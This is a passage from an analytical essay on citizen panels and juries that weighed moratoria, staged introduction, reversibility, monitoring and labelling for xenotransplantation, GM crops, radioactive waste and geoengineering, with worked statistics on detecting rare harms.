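In their final statements, 96 per cent of panellists raised laws and regulations, 82 per cent health risks, 81 per cent the state of knowledge and 80 per cent alternatives to animal organs, such as more human donors, mechanical devices or preventing disease. Panellists of every position raised these concerns. Most of those who said yes wanted strict and open legislation on every aspect of clinical trials before any transplants. Some who said "not now" asked for almost the same thing, including an accountability structure, ethics committees and a watchdog.

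Respondents to the surveys also rated how ten measures would affect their comfort with a government decision to go ahead. On the scale, 5 meant no effect and 10 meant much more comfortable.

| Measure | Forum panellists | Telephone sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on research with human subjects | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Rules on the care of animals | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Public information | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Lifelong monitoring of the patient | 8.2 | 6.4 |
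| Transplants only at designated centres | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Mandatory autopsy | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| Quarantine laws for an outbreak | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| International registry of patients | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Fair rules on who gets which organs | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Monitoring of family and close contacts | 7.7 | 5.9 |

The two groups gave almost the same ratings to designated centres, public information and animal welfare. They differed most on monitoring patients, monitoring their families and performing autopsies, all of which are ways of detecting an infection that has crossed from the animal. This may be because the panellists had spent a day with infectious disease specialists, who told them that unknown viruses were the greatest concern.

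Most of these measures cannot work as exit conditions. Lifelong monitoring and autopsies can happen only after a transplant. A legislature could pass the quarantine law or set up the registry beforehand, but this would show that the country was prepared for an infection, not how likely one was.

The advisory group drew on the 106 final answers to recommend that Canada not proceed with transplants into humans "at this time", because critical issues needed resolving first. It also wanted continued research that did not involve patients, strict legislation on clinical trials, more work on alternatives, and continued public involvement. It set no date, although four Toronto panellists had supported going ahead after at least five years.

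### Two majorities from one count

At the end, 37 panellists said never, 20 said not now and 49 said yes with conditions, while one person had left early. The first two groups together had 57 people, or 53 per cent, who were against going ahead at that time. The last two had 69 people, or 65 per cent, who were open to animal transplants later or on conditions. The telephone survey's 65 per cent measured something else. The advisory group used the first total and wrote that a majority of informed Canadians did not support animal transplants into humans at this time, although it added that most were not absolutely opposed.

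James Wright, a pathologist who worked on animal cells for transplantation, had helped to draft a proposed Canadian safety standard for the procedure and had testified at the Halifax forum. In July 2002 he argued in the Canadian Medical Association Journal that the line between "not yet" and "yes, if" was poorly defined and depended on how each group's discussion went. He thought the data fully supported only the conclusion that about two-thirds of informed panellists accepted animal transplants as a possible future treatment if they proved safe and effective.

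He also thought the question was too broad, because it covered both whole pig hearts and sealed capsules of animal cells, which might carry far less risk to the public. Wright considered trials of whole organs premature but saw little harm in some of the cell treatments. The panellists' answers give him some support, and a narrower halt might have matched their views better. Among those who returned the survey, 53 per cent would accept animal cells for a better quality of life in the long term, but only 32 per cent would accept an organ. In Vancouver, two panellists approved research on cells and tissue but refused it on organs.

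Wright's explanation for the differences between cities is weaker. The share who said yes with conditions ranged from 2 of 16 people in Vancouver to 12 of 18 in Saskatoon, and he suspected that the experts accounted for this. In three forums the transplantation or infectious disease specialist had worked on the draft safety standard, and 57 per cent of panellists there said yes, against 36 per cent elsewhere. Yet Yellowknife had no such expert and 14 of its 23 panellists said yes, while in Halifax, where Wright spoke, only 8 of 18 did. The six forums differed in their people, experts and discussions, so we cannot tell which of these made the difference.

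His complaint that nobody had explained the draft standard to the panellists was stronger. Many of them asked for regulations, and a committee had been drafting some since 1996. Their information pack did mention a proposed standard, in a chart of the approval process. But a draft is not binding, so their request for legislation still made sense.

The journal printed a reply in the same issue by two authors, one of them a paid consultant to Novartis, a drug company with an interest in selling animal transplants. They agreed that the question was vague, that the differences between the forums were a concern and that some of the experts were questionable choices. But they thought Wright and the association were both treating the forums as a vote. In their view, a consultation helps policymakers learn what worries lay people and what options lay people see, which they then weigh alongside the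 views of industry, patients and others.

The reply is right that 107 volunteers cannot vote on behalf of a country, but the count still matters because the advisory group based its main recommendation on a majority. The reply also offers no guidance to a minister who receives an application for a trial next month. The forums gave a clearer answer on that point than either side of the dispute suggests, as nobody ended the weekend in favour of going ahead without conditions. They were also fairly clear about a permanent ban, which about a third of the panellists wanted.

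These counts depend on how the panellists' wording is interpreted. The organisers counted the four people in Toronto who wanted to wait at least five years as "yes". Moving them to "not now" raises the number against going ahead at once from 57 to 61. The organisers also counted 20 people as "not now", but only 12 of them had chosen a position that mentioned the present or a later review. The other eight, in Vancouver, Toronto and Quebec City, had said "no, but" or "no, because". If all eight meant never, the number open to later or conditional use falls from 69 to 61. Both groups would still be majorities.

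The official verdict was therefore the answer that the fewest panellists gave. It can still be defended as the best summary. If those who said never preferred waiting to conditional approval, and those who said yes with conditions preferred waiting to a ban, then waiting would beat conditional approval by 57 to 49 and a ban by 69 to 37. Those preferences are plausible, but the organisers did not ask panellists for their second choices.

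### Two British juries on modified crops

Commercial growing of genetically modified crops was on hold in Britain in 2003 while the government ran field trials. Two citizens' juries, in Newcastle upon Tyne and St Albans, heard witnesses over six weeks that summer, and both concluded that the halt should continue. According to *GM moratorium ‘should continue’*, the 30 jurors also wanted the field trials to continue long term, immediate labelling of anything that might contain modified material, and more research on cross-pollination and health. Newcastle University wrote the report, and the Consumers' Association, Greenpeace, the Co-operative Group and the food manufacturer Unilever paid for it. Greenpeace campaigned against modified crops, so its funding calls for some caution, though the funders had differing interests.

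In *Impact of GM crops still causing concern*, written for the news agency PA and archived by the campaign site GMWatch, Brown (2003) wrote that the juries reported on 8 September, while the government did not expect to publish the results of its three-year trials before mid-October. The halt was in place pending evidence, and the jurors were asking to extend it a few weeks before some of that evidence came in.

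The juries said they could accept modified crops that were part of a move away from heavy use of farm chemicals, and they thought some conventional farming already did as much damage as modified crops might. They were stricter about food, and wanted the government to keep modified food and products from animals fed on modified crops off the shelves because too little was known about the health effects.

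Another British jury had split these questions differently five months earlier. The Food Standards Agency, the government's food regulator, asked 15 people from Slough whether modified food should be "available to buy" in Britain. After three days they voted yes, nine to six. According to FoodNavigator's *FSA jury finds GM foods 'not guilty'* (2003), their main reasons were confidence in safety measures, freedom of choice and moving with the times. But the jurors also agreed unanimously that growing modified crops would be irreversible, and that farmers should not start until there had been more time to understand the long-term effects on the environment.

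The agency's press release led with the jury's favourable verdict. In *Food Standards Agency hides unanimous findings of citizens’ jury that GM crops* (2003), GeneWatch UK, a campaign group whose director had testified to the jury, accused the agency of distorting the result. The director quoted the release as saying that "a number of jurors" had concerns about matters including the environmental impact of growing the crops, a phrase that suggests a minority. The agency replied in The Grocer, a trade magazine, that every juror had agreed the wording of the release and that its published board papers contained the conclusions on crops. Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only the release would still have missed that the jury, though split on the food, was unanimous on growing the crops.

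Critics also objected to the question. GMWatch's *How the FSA's "citizens' jury" was fixed* quotes a witness who predicted a yes from the wording alone, and criticises the lack of a panel of interested groups to oversee the process. The nine-to-six vote suggests that the wording did not force a yes. But the question was about selling GM food, not growing GM crops, so the jury's firmest conclusion addressed something the agency had not asked about.

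### An exit that research can reach

A halt can end in an orderly way if researchers can meet the condition for lifting it without doing what it forbids. The British field trials came fairly close to this. While commercial growing waited, researchers compared ordinary crops with crops modified to tolerate a weedkiller, which lets a farmer spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The results for beet, spring oilseed rape and maize were out by November 2003. Third World Network's *GM oilseed and beet damaging to biodiversity* (2003), a summary from a campaign network, reports that weeds in modified beet weighed one-sixth as much as those in ordinary beet, and weeds in modified oilseed rape about one-third as much. The researchers concluded that spraying these two crops harmed biodiversity. In maize, the modified plots had more weeds than the ordinary ones. The juries had already objected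 that modified crops cleared away weeds that wildlife needed, and the measurements supported that objection for beet and oilseed rape but not for maize.

The trials worked because the question was narrow, but they could not show whether modified food was safe to eat in the long run or how much pollen would spread if thousands of farmers grew the crops. The trials were also a small release themselves, since the crops stood in open fields. The juries asked for trials "in the long term" but did not say what result would be good enough to end the halt. Their remark about farm chemicals was more useful, because researchers can measure how much farmers spray and a government could have turned the remark into a test.

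The Canadian conditions were more mixed. Before any patient received an organ, breeders could try to raise pigs free of known infections, laboratories could study whether pig viruses infect human cells, and Parliament could pass a law on consent and liability. Other demands had no clear test for when they were met. Some panellists wanted to "ensure minimal risk" without saying how much risk was minimal, and the advisory group conceded that establishing the level of risk would be difficult. Of those who answered the survey, 46 per cent thought that people who wanted to proceed should establish the risk, and 35 per cent thought that people who did not want to proceed should. Because nobody can prove that an unknown virus is absent, the side that has to establish the risk is likely to lose.

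Wright argued that only small, well-regulated trials in patients could show whether animal transplants were safe and effective, so a halt on trials until researchers had shown this would never end. This is a serious objection to any condition for lifting a halt that demands proof of safety in people. It is weaker against a condition that requires specific results from animals and laboratories before the first small trial, which is roughly what many of the panellists wanted and what regulators ask of new drugs. Wright also doubted that anyone would pay for laboratory research in a country that had barred its use in patients, and a halt is useful only if research continues during it.

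A country can also wait for results from elsewhere. Some of the Canadians who opposed going ahead suggested following research in other countries. Pacho, Cronin and colleagues (2026) write in *Why ask about public attitudes toward xenotransplantation now?* that the world's first clinical trial of kidneys from genetically modified pigs is now under way, 25 years after the forums met. A government that had kept its halt in place could use the findings without exposing its own patients to the trial's risks. But patients in another country would be taking those risks, and a new infection that began in the trial might still cross the border.

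## Demands that a technology come in stages and can be undone

A moratorium postpones the first use of a technology. Some panels have instead accepted a first use, provided it is small and can be undone later. People who ask for this usually speak of reversibility, but they may mean any of four things, and a technology can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of reversibility

The CFC coolant in a 1955 refrigerator illustrates all four. Governments could stop further use, and did so by ending production. They could recall some of the coolant already sold, because workers can drain it from an old refrigerator, but nobody can collect gas that has leaked. They could not repair the damage, because the ozone layer recovers only slowly and by itself. They did have an alternative, because industry could supply other coolants and nobody had to give up refrigerators.

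A farmer can stop sowing a modified crop and go back to ordinary seed, if someone still sells it. But the Norwegian panel of 1996 learned that nobody can in practice remove a gene once it has spread. With buried nuclear waste, stopping further deliveries leaves the waste already underground in place, so being able to retrieve it matters more.

Stopping a technology can be dangerous. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Bellamy (2017) explains in *Why you need to get involved in the geoengineering debate* that the temperature would rebound abruptly if people stopped, and that the rise could be very sharp if they had not cut emissions in the meantime. A panel that asked only for the power to stop would not be able to use it safely.

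### The British panel on radioactive waste

Some radioactive waste stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years. Most experts want to bury it in deep rock and seal the entrance, so that safety does not depend on anyone looking after it. In 1999 a British consensus conference considered what to do with this waste. The Centre for Economic and Environmental Development (UK CEED) organised it with money from two public bodies and Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company.

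The organisers wrote to 4,000 people on the electoral register without naming the subject. Just over 120 were interested, and about 70 remained interested after learning what it was. The organisers picked 16, and 15 took part. One of them, Anna Hiett, later described the experience to engineers and regulators at a seminar in Sweden. The International Atomic Energy Agency published the proceedings as *Retrievability of high level waste and spent nuclear fuel* (2000).

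The organisers asked the panel to consider the "effective and publicly acceptable long term management" of the country's radioactive waste. Its members wrote their report after two preparatory weekends and two days of questioning experts. A government consultation paper, *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely* (2001), reprints their conclusions. They wanted the waste moved from the surface and "stored underground", but it had to be "monitorable and retrievable". They also wrote that cost "cannot be an issue" and that the country had to leave options open for future solutions.

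The panel was therefore asking for the waste to be retrievable, so that later generations would have another option. Its members avoided the word "disposal" because it sounded too final. According to Hiett, they could not agree on what counted as deep, though the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that they had recommended shallow burial at one site.

The panel's members unanimously wanted the waste to stay accessible, but the hearings had little influence on this view. Hiett called it a gut reaction that needed little debate. Some members changed their minds about nuclear power, safety or transport during the process, but none did about access. A Swiss participant in the seminar said that consensus conferences in his country had also found no difference between informed and uninformed opinion. The verdict is good evidence of what people want from a waste store, but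 weaker evidence of what they would conclude after weighing the case for sealing it.

The panel had not discussed whether it would still want access to the waste if that made the waste more dangerous. When the chair asked Hiett about this, she spoke only for herself and said that giving people in 50 or 5,000 years a chance to do something was more acceptable to the public. Another participant asked how much confidence the panel would need before it accepted final disposal, and she replied that time had been limited. The panel had set no condition for ending open storage.

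According to an article from IIED, a British research institute on environment and development, Greenpeace thought that people living near a future site and later generations were unlikely to accept any national consensus on waste that they had not been asked to agree to.

### The French panel on Cigéo

The organisers of a French citizens' conference in 2013–14 partly addressed the first of these concerns. Andra, the French waste agency, planned a deep repository called Cigéo in clay beneath the border of two rural departments, Meuse and Haute-Marne. Nearly half of the 17 panel members lived in one of these departments. The National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) had added the conference to a wider public debate in which public meetings had proved impossible to hold.

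The members came from a polling institute's list. They had two weekends of training and heard 26 people for and against the project, according to evidence given to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Their task was to give an opinion on managing radioactive waste, and on Cigéo in particular. They adopted the opinion unanimously.

The panel in CNDP's *Avis du panel de citoyens* (2014) was not, a priori, hostile to Cigéo, on condition that Andra took the time for full-scale tests in real conditions and that the results were satisfactory, especially on risks and on retrieving the waste. It saw no urgency, because existing waste needed to cool for at least 60 years before burial. Elsewhere, the opinion links this cooling time to the most dangerous waste. According to Andra, the other kind of waste meant for Cigéo makes up nearly 90 per cent of the volume, and cooling is less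 of a reason to delay burying it.

Several speakers had confused retrievability with reversibility, so the panel took definitions from the French nuclear safety authority. Retrievability is the ability to get the waste out again, whatever the cost and effort. Reversibility is the ability to go back on decisions made while the repository is being introduced step by step. The panel called retrievability a precondition of reversibility and wanted it to last until the end of operation, about a century, which contradicted a written answer from Andra. It pointed out that the tunnels holding the waste must then not deform too much. It also wanted research on other solutions to continue.

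Andra's board replied three months later with a decision that added a pilot phase at the start of operation (Andra, 2014). Staff would first run tests without radioactive material and then bury a representative sample of real waste. They would check the equipment and risk controls, and practise removing packages, monitoring the tunnels and sealing them. Andra also promised to design the repository so that operators could remove packages throughout its century of operation. A master plan, approved by the state, would set out the stages and be revised after the pilot and at least every ten years after that.

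| Step | Andra's timetable during the debate | Andra's timetable from May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Application for a licence | 2015 | End of 2017 |
| Government decree granting it | 2018 | About 2020 |
| Start of operation | 2025, as full industrial use | 2025, as a pilot phase |
| First review | 2030 | After the pilot phase |

Andra planned the full-scale test that the panel had asked for, but probably later than the panel wanted. The panel had called the licensing timetable unrealistic without such a test, whereas Andra scheduled it after the licence and the first construction work. The planned opening date did not change.

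The panel was not solely responsible for the pilot. Andra's board listed the panel's opinion among the documents it had considered, but on this point it cited the CNDP's review of the whole debate, which had reported that some people found the timetable far too tight and that a pilot stage would be a significant advance. Because the panel and the wider debate had reached similar conclusions, nobody can tell whether Andra would have acted on the panel's opinion alone.

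### Whether an open repository is less safe

Many engineers at the Swedish seminar had doubts about retrievability. A sealed repository relies on its containers, the material packed around them and the rock. If operators leave the rooms open, heat from the waste can weaken the rock and the rooms may collapse. Inspectors also have to keep checking that nobody diverts material usable in weapons, and some institution must go on paying and keeping records for generations. Some experts thought leaving the rooms open broke a basic rule of radiation protection, which is to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

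The usual reply distinguishes two arrangements. In one, operators bury the waste as they normally would but make sure they can reverse each step. The case for safety then stays much the same, although operators may need stronger packages or a cooler layout. In the other, they leave the rooms open for a long time, and the seminar concluded that nobody had fully assessed the safety of doing so.

American engineers offered a stronger reply from their plans for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where open tunnels were part of the safety design. Ventilation would carry away heat and moisture, and after about 125 years the tunnels could be sealed without the rock reaching the boiling point of water. With reasonable maintenance they could stay open for 300 years, a period the designers allowed partly because members of the public thought early closure gave too little assurance. But those tunnels would lie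 in dry rock about 300 metres above the water table. Even there, specialists in rock mechanics were reluctant to predict how long the tunnels would hold, and expected them to need substantial reinforcement after about a century. The reply does not apply to clay, and the French panel had itself raised the danger of deformation.

Part of the dispute is about fairness and would remain even if the engineers agreed. *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely* notes that a sealed facility protects later generations without relying on their actions, but prevents them from using later scientific advances. A Dutch environmental group, whose study the seminar discussed, thought it more ethical for each generation to choose its own method and pass on the knowledge and money needed to do the same. People who put safety first tend to see that as passing on a burden.

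The objection is weaker against the French demand than the British one, because the French panel wanted packages to remain retrievable while people were still working in the repository and accepted that closure would follow. The British panel wanted access until someone found a solution, which might never happen.

### What made outdoor experiments seem controllable

Solar geoengineering raises the question of reversibility earlier, because people already disagree about the first outdoor experiments. In 2017 a group at Harvard planned to release a small amount of reflective particles from a balloon 20 kilometres up. Researchers who propose such tests usually stress that the tests are small.

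Bellamy, Lezaun and Palmer (2017), in *Public perceptions of geoengineering research governance*, ran three deliberative workshops to ask members of the public what would make a geoengineering experiment acceptable. The workshops gave majority decisions, individual choice and consensus equal standing. Acceptability depended mainly on whether participants thought people could control the experiment. They judged this by how well the experiment was contained, how uncertain its outcome was, whether its effects were reversible, and how purely scientific its purpose was.

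The size and location of a test predicted their concerns poorly. Bellamy illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. People might reject a small indoor experiment if they suspected private interests behind it, and accept a large outdoor one that released nothing into the environment. He also gives the real example of a British project to spray a little water from a pipe held up by a balloon. Its organisers cancelled it over concerns about intellectual property, which using less water would not have resolved.

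Three workshops are a small sample, and later exercises only partly support the finding. CSPO (2019), a research centre on science policy, reports that participants in American deliberations strongly preferred methods that seemed natural to them. Fewer than 20 per cent of the groups favoured putting particles into the stratosphere, the method that scientists discuss most. This also suggests that people consider what a test releases as well as how much. But size did matter in a British dialogue commissioned by the Natural Environment Research Council, where participants welcomed computer modelling, had mixed views on moving to real experiments and were cautious about large ones (NERC 2026). They may have treated size as a sign of poor containment, which would reconcile the results.

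The difference matters for regulators because legal and ethical frameworks often sort experiments simply into "small-scale" and "large-scale", a practice that *Differentiating solar radiation modification field experiments* (2026) criticises. If Bellamy and his colleagues are right, a limit on kilograms released would let through some tests that people object to and stop others they would accept.

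### How a staged introduction works

In a staged introduction, developers start small and observe the results for a set period. A decision rule specifies which results allow the next step and who judges them. If the results meet the rule, use expands to the next size and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a new food additive causes a serious illness in one person in 10,000, and nobody suspects it. The table shows what happens if the number of people eating it grows tenfold at each stage.

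| People in the stage | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03 | 3 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 26 per cent |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95 per cent |

The first stage would almost certainly look safe, and the second probably would too. By the third, the harm would very likely have appeared, after about three cases. If a whole country of 60 million people had eaten the additive from the start, there would have been about 6,000 cases. Small stages protect people even when nobody knows what to look for, as long as doctors notice the illness and connect it with the additive, which depends on monitoring between stages.

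The observation period must be longer than the time the harm takes to appear. If an illness takes ten years to develop and each of the three stages lasts two, all three will look safe. The scheme also assumes that harm grows with use. A small first stage gives little protection against a harm that spreads, such as the pig virus that worried the Canadian panellists. This may be why the workshop participants asked about containment as well as size.

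### Three ways that staging fails

Some effects appear only at full scale. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* cites the climate scholars Robock and Hulme for the claim that researchers can test the response of the whole climate system only by treating the planet itself. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* describes a March 2014 workshop where researchers drew up a range of possible field tests, partly to correct the assumption that any useful test must be large enough to affect other countries. Both sides may be right, since a small test could show how particles behave in the air but not how they would change a continent's rainfall. Similarly, operators at Cigéo can find out within a few years whether they can remove a waste package, but no pilot can show how a seal will perform over thousands of years.

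A project can also move to its next stage automatically. Under Canada's 30-day rule, animal transplant trials could go ahead if regulators did not object in that time. Under Andra's 2014 plan, routine operation would follow once Andra had written its own review of the pilot, and the plan named no result that would prevent it. Parliament tightened these conditions in 2016. According to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, the pilot must support the case for safety before the state decides whether to authorise full operation.

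Even so, two years later local observers were still asking basic questions about the decision, including how the pilot would end, who would decide, and whether building work would stop in the meantime. These questions appear in *Le processus co-construction de la gouvernance de Cigéo* (2018), by ANCCLI, the national association of the local committees that follow nuclear sites. In *Critères de réussite et points de vigilance de la phase industrielle pilote* (2025), ANCCLI argued that nobody can judge the pilot's success separately from the requirements in the licence application and in the safety authority's permit. That would give the decision rule a source outside Andra, which matters because the people running a pilot can accept almost any result if nobody has agreed beforehand what counts as failure.

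The third problem is that investment can make stopping too costly. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* suggests that small experiments may build momentum among researchers and funders for larger and riskier ones. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose a repository costs 10 billion euros to build and 5 billion to run, while another solution costs 12 billion in all. Before construction, the other solution is 3 billion cheaper. Once the repository is built, running it costs 5 billion and switching still costs 12 billion, so a test result would have to be much worse than before construction to justify switching. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is hardest to change by the time people understand it.

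Cigéo is exposed to this because the pilot comes after the first tunnels. Andra estimated in 2010 that the whole project would cost 35 billion euros over a century, and under its 2014 timetable, work on roads, power and a railway link would start in 2015. The panel unintentionally added to the pressure by asking that Cigéo, if it went ahead, bring the area transport links, training, housing and fast internet, which it considered fair compensation. A region that has received these things, and the jobs that go with them, has more to lose if the pilot disappoints.

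Stopping a technology is easier when an alternative is ready. The French panel asked for safer surface storage at once, and for research on solutions that might replace deep burial as well as ones that might complement it. In its decision, Andra promised further studies only of operations "complementary" to burial.

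## Demands for monitoring and labelling

Introducing a technology in stages limits harm only if someone notices the harm before the next stage begins. Panels that accept a first use therefore tend to ask for monitoring, and most panels on genetically modified food have also wanted labels. They often list the two demands together, although monitoring is meant to detect harm and labels let people avoid a product whether or not it is harmful.

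### The five parts of a monitoring scheme

Some maize is modified with a gene from a soil bacterium so that it makes its own insecticide, the Bt toxin. A few insects may survive the toxin and breed until it no longer works against the pest. Monitoring for this resistance requires five things.

Researchers have to measure a baseline before farmers sow the crop, in this case the share of the pest that already survives a standard dose. Otherwise nobody can tell whether 2 per cent survival in the fourth year is a change. They also need a specific sign of harm to measure, here the same share each year, because an instruction to watch for "effects on nature" is too vague for a field worker to follow. They need to agree on a threshold in advance, such as five times the baseline, or people will argue about whether each result is bad enough. The person taking the measurements should be independent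 of the company selling the seed, which loses money if the figure is high. Someone must also have the power to stop sales once the figure passes the threshold. If the laboratory reports to an agency that cannot suspend a licence, the scheme will record the harm without reducing it.

### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

The food additive in the previous section made one person in 10,000 ill, so once 30,000 people had eaten it, there was a 95 per cent chance that at least one had become ill. Each person had a 0.9999 chance of staying well. The chance that *n* people all stay well is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 30,000. Dividing three by the rate of harm approximates the number of people needed, which is 300 for a harm that affects one in 100 and three million for one in a million.

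This is close to the best case, because it assumes that doctors spot every illness and know what caused it. If they report only one case in ten, the number rises to 300,000. One case seldom convinces anybody, and even with full reporting, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three requires about 63,000 people. Detecting the harm is much harder if people also get the illness without the additive. If one person in 100 does, the additive raises the total by only 1 per cent. Researchers would have to compare about 8 million people who ate it with 8 million who did not for the expected difference to reach even twice the usual random variation.

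A delay before harm appears makes the problem worse, because more people are exposed before monitoring can detect it. If a product starts with 1,000 users, the number doubles every year and the harm takes five years to show, 32,000 people will have been exposed by the time the first cases can appear. The table applies this growth to a harm that affects one in 10,000 users, assuming that stopping use does not prevent illness in people already exposed.

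| Years since launch | Users so far | Users who started at least five years ago | Chance that a case has appeared | Cases to expect, sooner or later, among users so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 10 per cent | 3 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 4,000 | 33 per cent | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 32,000 | 96 per cent | 102 |

If regulators waited until they had a 96 per cent chance of having seen a case, there would already be a million users and about a hundred illnesses still to come. If they instead held the number of users at 32,000 from the fifth year, they would have the same chance of seeing a case by the tenth year, with about three illnesses in all. Monitoring therefore protects people much better when something else slows the technology's spread.

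### What nobody is looking for

These calculations assume that somebody would recognise a case, which is reasonable under uncertainty. Owners of Bt maize fields know that pests may become resistant, and each year of measurements gives them better odds.

When nobody knows what harm a technology might cause, people cannot choose which signs of it to monitor. Inspectors who followed every refrigerator sold in 1955 would have recorded failed motors and leaking coolant, but they would not have measured the ozone layer, because nobody had connected it with refrigerators. Monitoring can still be of some use if it records where the product went, when, and who used it, so that researchers can search the records once someone suspects a harm. A panel can ask for such records without knowing what they will be needed for.

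### The Danish panel of 1999

The Danish Board of Technology held a consensus conference on genetically modified food on 12–15 March 1999, when such food was becoming more common in Danish supermarkets and much of the public remained sceptical. The panel of 14 citizens put ten questions to 13 experts, including the president of Greenpeace Denmark, officials from the food and nature agencies, and the head of patents at the food company Danisco Ingredients. The Board published the panel's report, which Paolo Costantini translated into Italian as *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999).

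The panel had no doubt that producing modified food would affect the natural cycle, but the experts disagreed strongly about how dangerous this was. Some thought harm was unlikely but could be enormous. The panel concluded that the disagreement came from ideology as well as science, which made it hard to reach a sound conclusion at the time. It could not get a clear figure for how much toxin the modified crops produced, or any information on whether modified food might cause new diseases. Denmark had handled so few applications that the panel thought it impossible to judge whether the existing controls were good enough.

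The panel favoured allowing the technology under conditions, many of which concerned the years after approval. Its demands are compared below with the five parts of a monitoring scheme.

| Part of the scheme | What the panel asked for |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Records of all relevant data on sites and growing methods, but no measurements before sowing |
| Sign of harm | The growth of resistance; the panel also worried about residues in the soil and harm to useful organisms |
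| Threshold | None |
| Observer | Public authorities with enough money and independence, alongside companies' own checks |
| Power to stop | Withdrawal if a company breaks the rules, and a licence that runs for seven years at most |

The main weakness is that the panel did not say what finding would make the crops unacceptable. It wanted somebody to monitor them for a period, "for example 7 years", and then judge whether growing them was still acceptable. The rule on withdrawal also covers only companies that break the law or the terms of their licence. A company that obeyed every rule and still caused damage could keep its licence until the monitoring period ended, unless the authorities acted on the panel's more general wish that production should always reflect current knowledge of the risks.

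The time limit partly makes up for both problems. When a licence expires, the company has to apply again, and the regulator can ask about dangers that nobody had thought of seven years earlier, without having to find a reason to stop the crop, as it would under a permanent licence. A time limit therefore gives some protection against unforeseen dangers, which a fixed list of measurements does not. How much protection it gives depends on its length. In the example above, with a five-year delay and users doubling every year, a regulator reviewing the product after seven years would have had only a one-in-three chance of seeing any illness, so a clean record would be weak grounds for renewal. The example concerns people who eat a product, and a change in the soil might show sooner or much later.

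Some of the panel's other demands would be useful whatever went wrong. It wanted gene and seed banks to offset the effects of irreversible actions, so that breeders could recover an old variety if it disappeared from the fields. It also wanted producers to be liable for damage to health or the environment, but expected that it would often be hard to show which one was responsible. It therefore proposed a levy on all producers for a compensation fund. Victims could then receive money without proving whose crop had caused the damage, though they would presumably still have to show that a modified crop had caused it.

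The panel was more relaxed about who does the monitoring, and accepted companies' own checks, based on trust between them and the authorities, as long as the checks were open to interested parties and someone kept checking that the trust was justified. It also thought that private firms dominated research and that public authorities needed more money to match the firms' expertise. It proposed that companies pay a fee for each authorisation to fund independent research on subjects that mattered to society but not much to the companies. This is probably the most practical of its demands, because independent observers are hard to find if all the specialists work for the firms they are supposed to check.

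The Danish panel, like the Norwegian and French ones, rejected antibiotic-resistance marker genes. It also wanted regulators to assess each food separately, with a wide safety margin and animal feeding trials.

### Labels as a way to choose

The Danish panel wanted shoppers to have a real choice between modified and unmodified food. A label can give them that, but it does not make the food safer to eat or protect people who refuse it but live next to the fields where it grows. Labels help indirectly by making food traceable. If an illness appears, investigators can find out who ate the product and shops know what to take off the shelves.

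The Norwegian panel listed four kinds of modified food, according to the National Committees for Research Ethics: food that is itself a modified organism, such as a tomato; food with such an organism as an ingredient, such as soup powder; food made with a modified organism that stays in the product, such as bread baked with modified yeast; and food made from a modified organism that no longer contains the modified genes, such as soya oil. Laboratory tests can detect modified genes in the tomato but not in the oil, so labelling the oil requires keeping track of the beans used to make it.

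The panel thought Danish shoppers wanted to know whether anyone had used gene technology at any point, but the EU rules that Denmark followed in 1999 covered only what could be detected in the product. The panel asked for labels explaining how and how far producers had used gene technology. It also asked for a law requiring producers and retailers to be able to show where a product came from, with records stating whether anyone had used gene technology and why.

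The Norwegian panel had foreseen this trouble when it considered marking every link of the chain. Farmers, shippers, mills and factories would have to keep two streams of goods apart, and a mistake at any stage would make the final label false. The Danish panel expected modified and unmodified plants to get mixed at harvest. Denmark's environment minister, Svend Auken, described a larger obstacle ten days after the conference, in a parliamentary debate printed in Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 90* (1999). Much of the soya in Danish animal feed came from the United States, where suppliers mixed modified and ordinary beans. The mixing took the choice away from farmers and food chains as well as shoppers, and he wanted the EU to look for suppliers in other countries.

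A month later, a speaker in the same parliament said that labelling everything would require separate supplies and official supervision of all feed and livestock production (Folketingstidende, 1999). This would be expensive, the speaker said, and might come closer to a surveillance society than people would like. The burden depends on how far back along the supply chain the label reaches. A label on tomatoes needs much less paperwork than one on the meat of animals that ate modified soya.

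### Whether labels signal a danger that nobody has shown

The same speaker pointed out that modified foods carried no particular health risk and, unlike traditional foods, had to pass a thorough check before sale. A special label might therefore frighten people away from food that is as safe as the rest. The safety evidence partly supports this objection. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reported that many millions of people had eaten food made from modified crops and that nobody anywhere had found verifiable toxic or nutritional harm from it.

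That record is good evidence against a common or distinctive harm. It is much weaker evidence against a small rise in an ordinary disease, especially if nobody recorded who had eaten what. Sir John Krebs, who headed Britain's Food Standards Agency, chaired an international conference on modified food in Edinburgh in 2000 and summed up the evidence on health with "So far so good". But he also called for continued testing and for monitoring of people who ate the food, according to Farmers Weekly's *No harm from gene food so far* (2000). He suggested labels as a way to let consumers choose, according to a summary of his conference report by IATP, an American policy institute.

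People also have reasons other than safety to avoid modified food. The Norwegian panel mentioned religious and philosophical groups, and the Danish panel worried about monopolies because a few companies sold both the modified plants and the pesticides used with them. Labels are useful to shoppers with such concerns even if every health study is reassuring.

Still, a label could mislead buyers who take it as a warning, and only evidence about buyers can show how many do. The Norwegian panel asked its experts whether anyone knew how information and labelling influenced consumers, but its report covers only the effect of information. Much probably depends on the wording, since buyers are less likely to see a warning in a plain statement that producers used genetic engineering than in a large symbol on the front of the packet.

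### Monitoring in EU law

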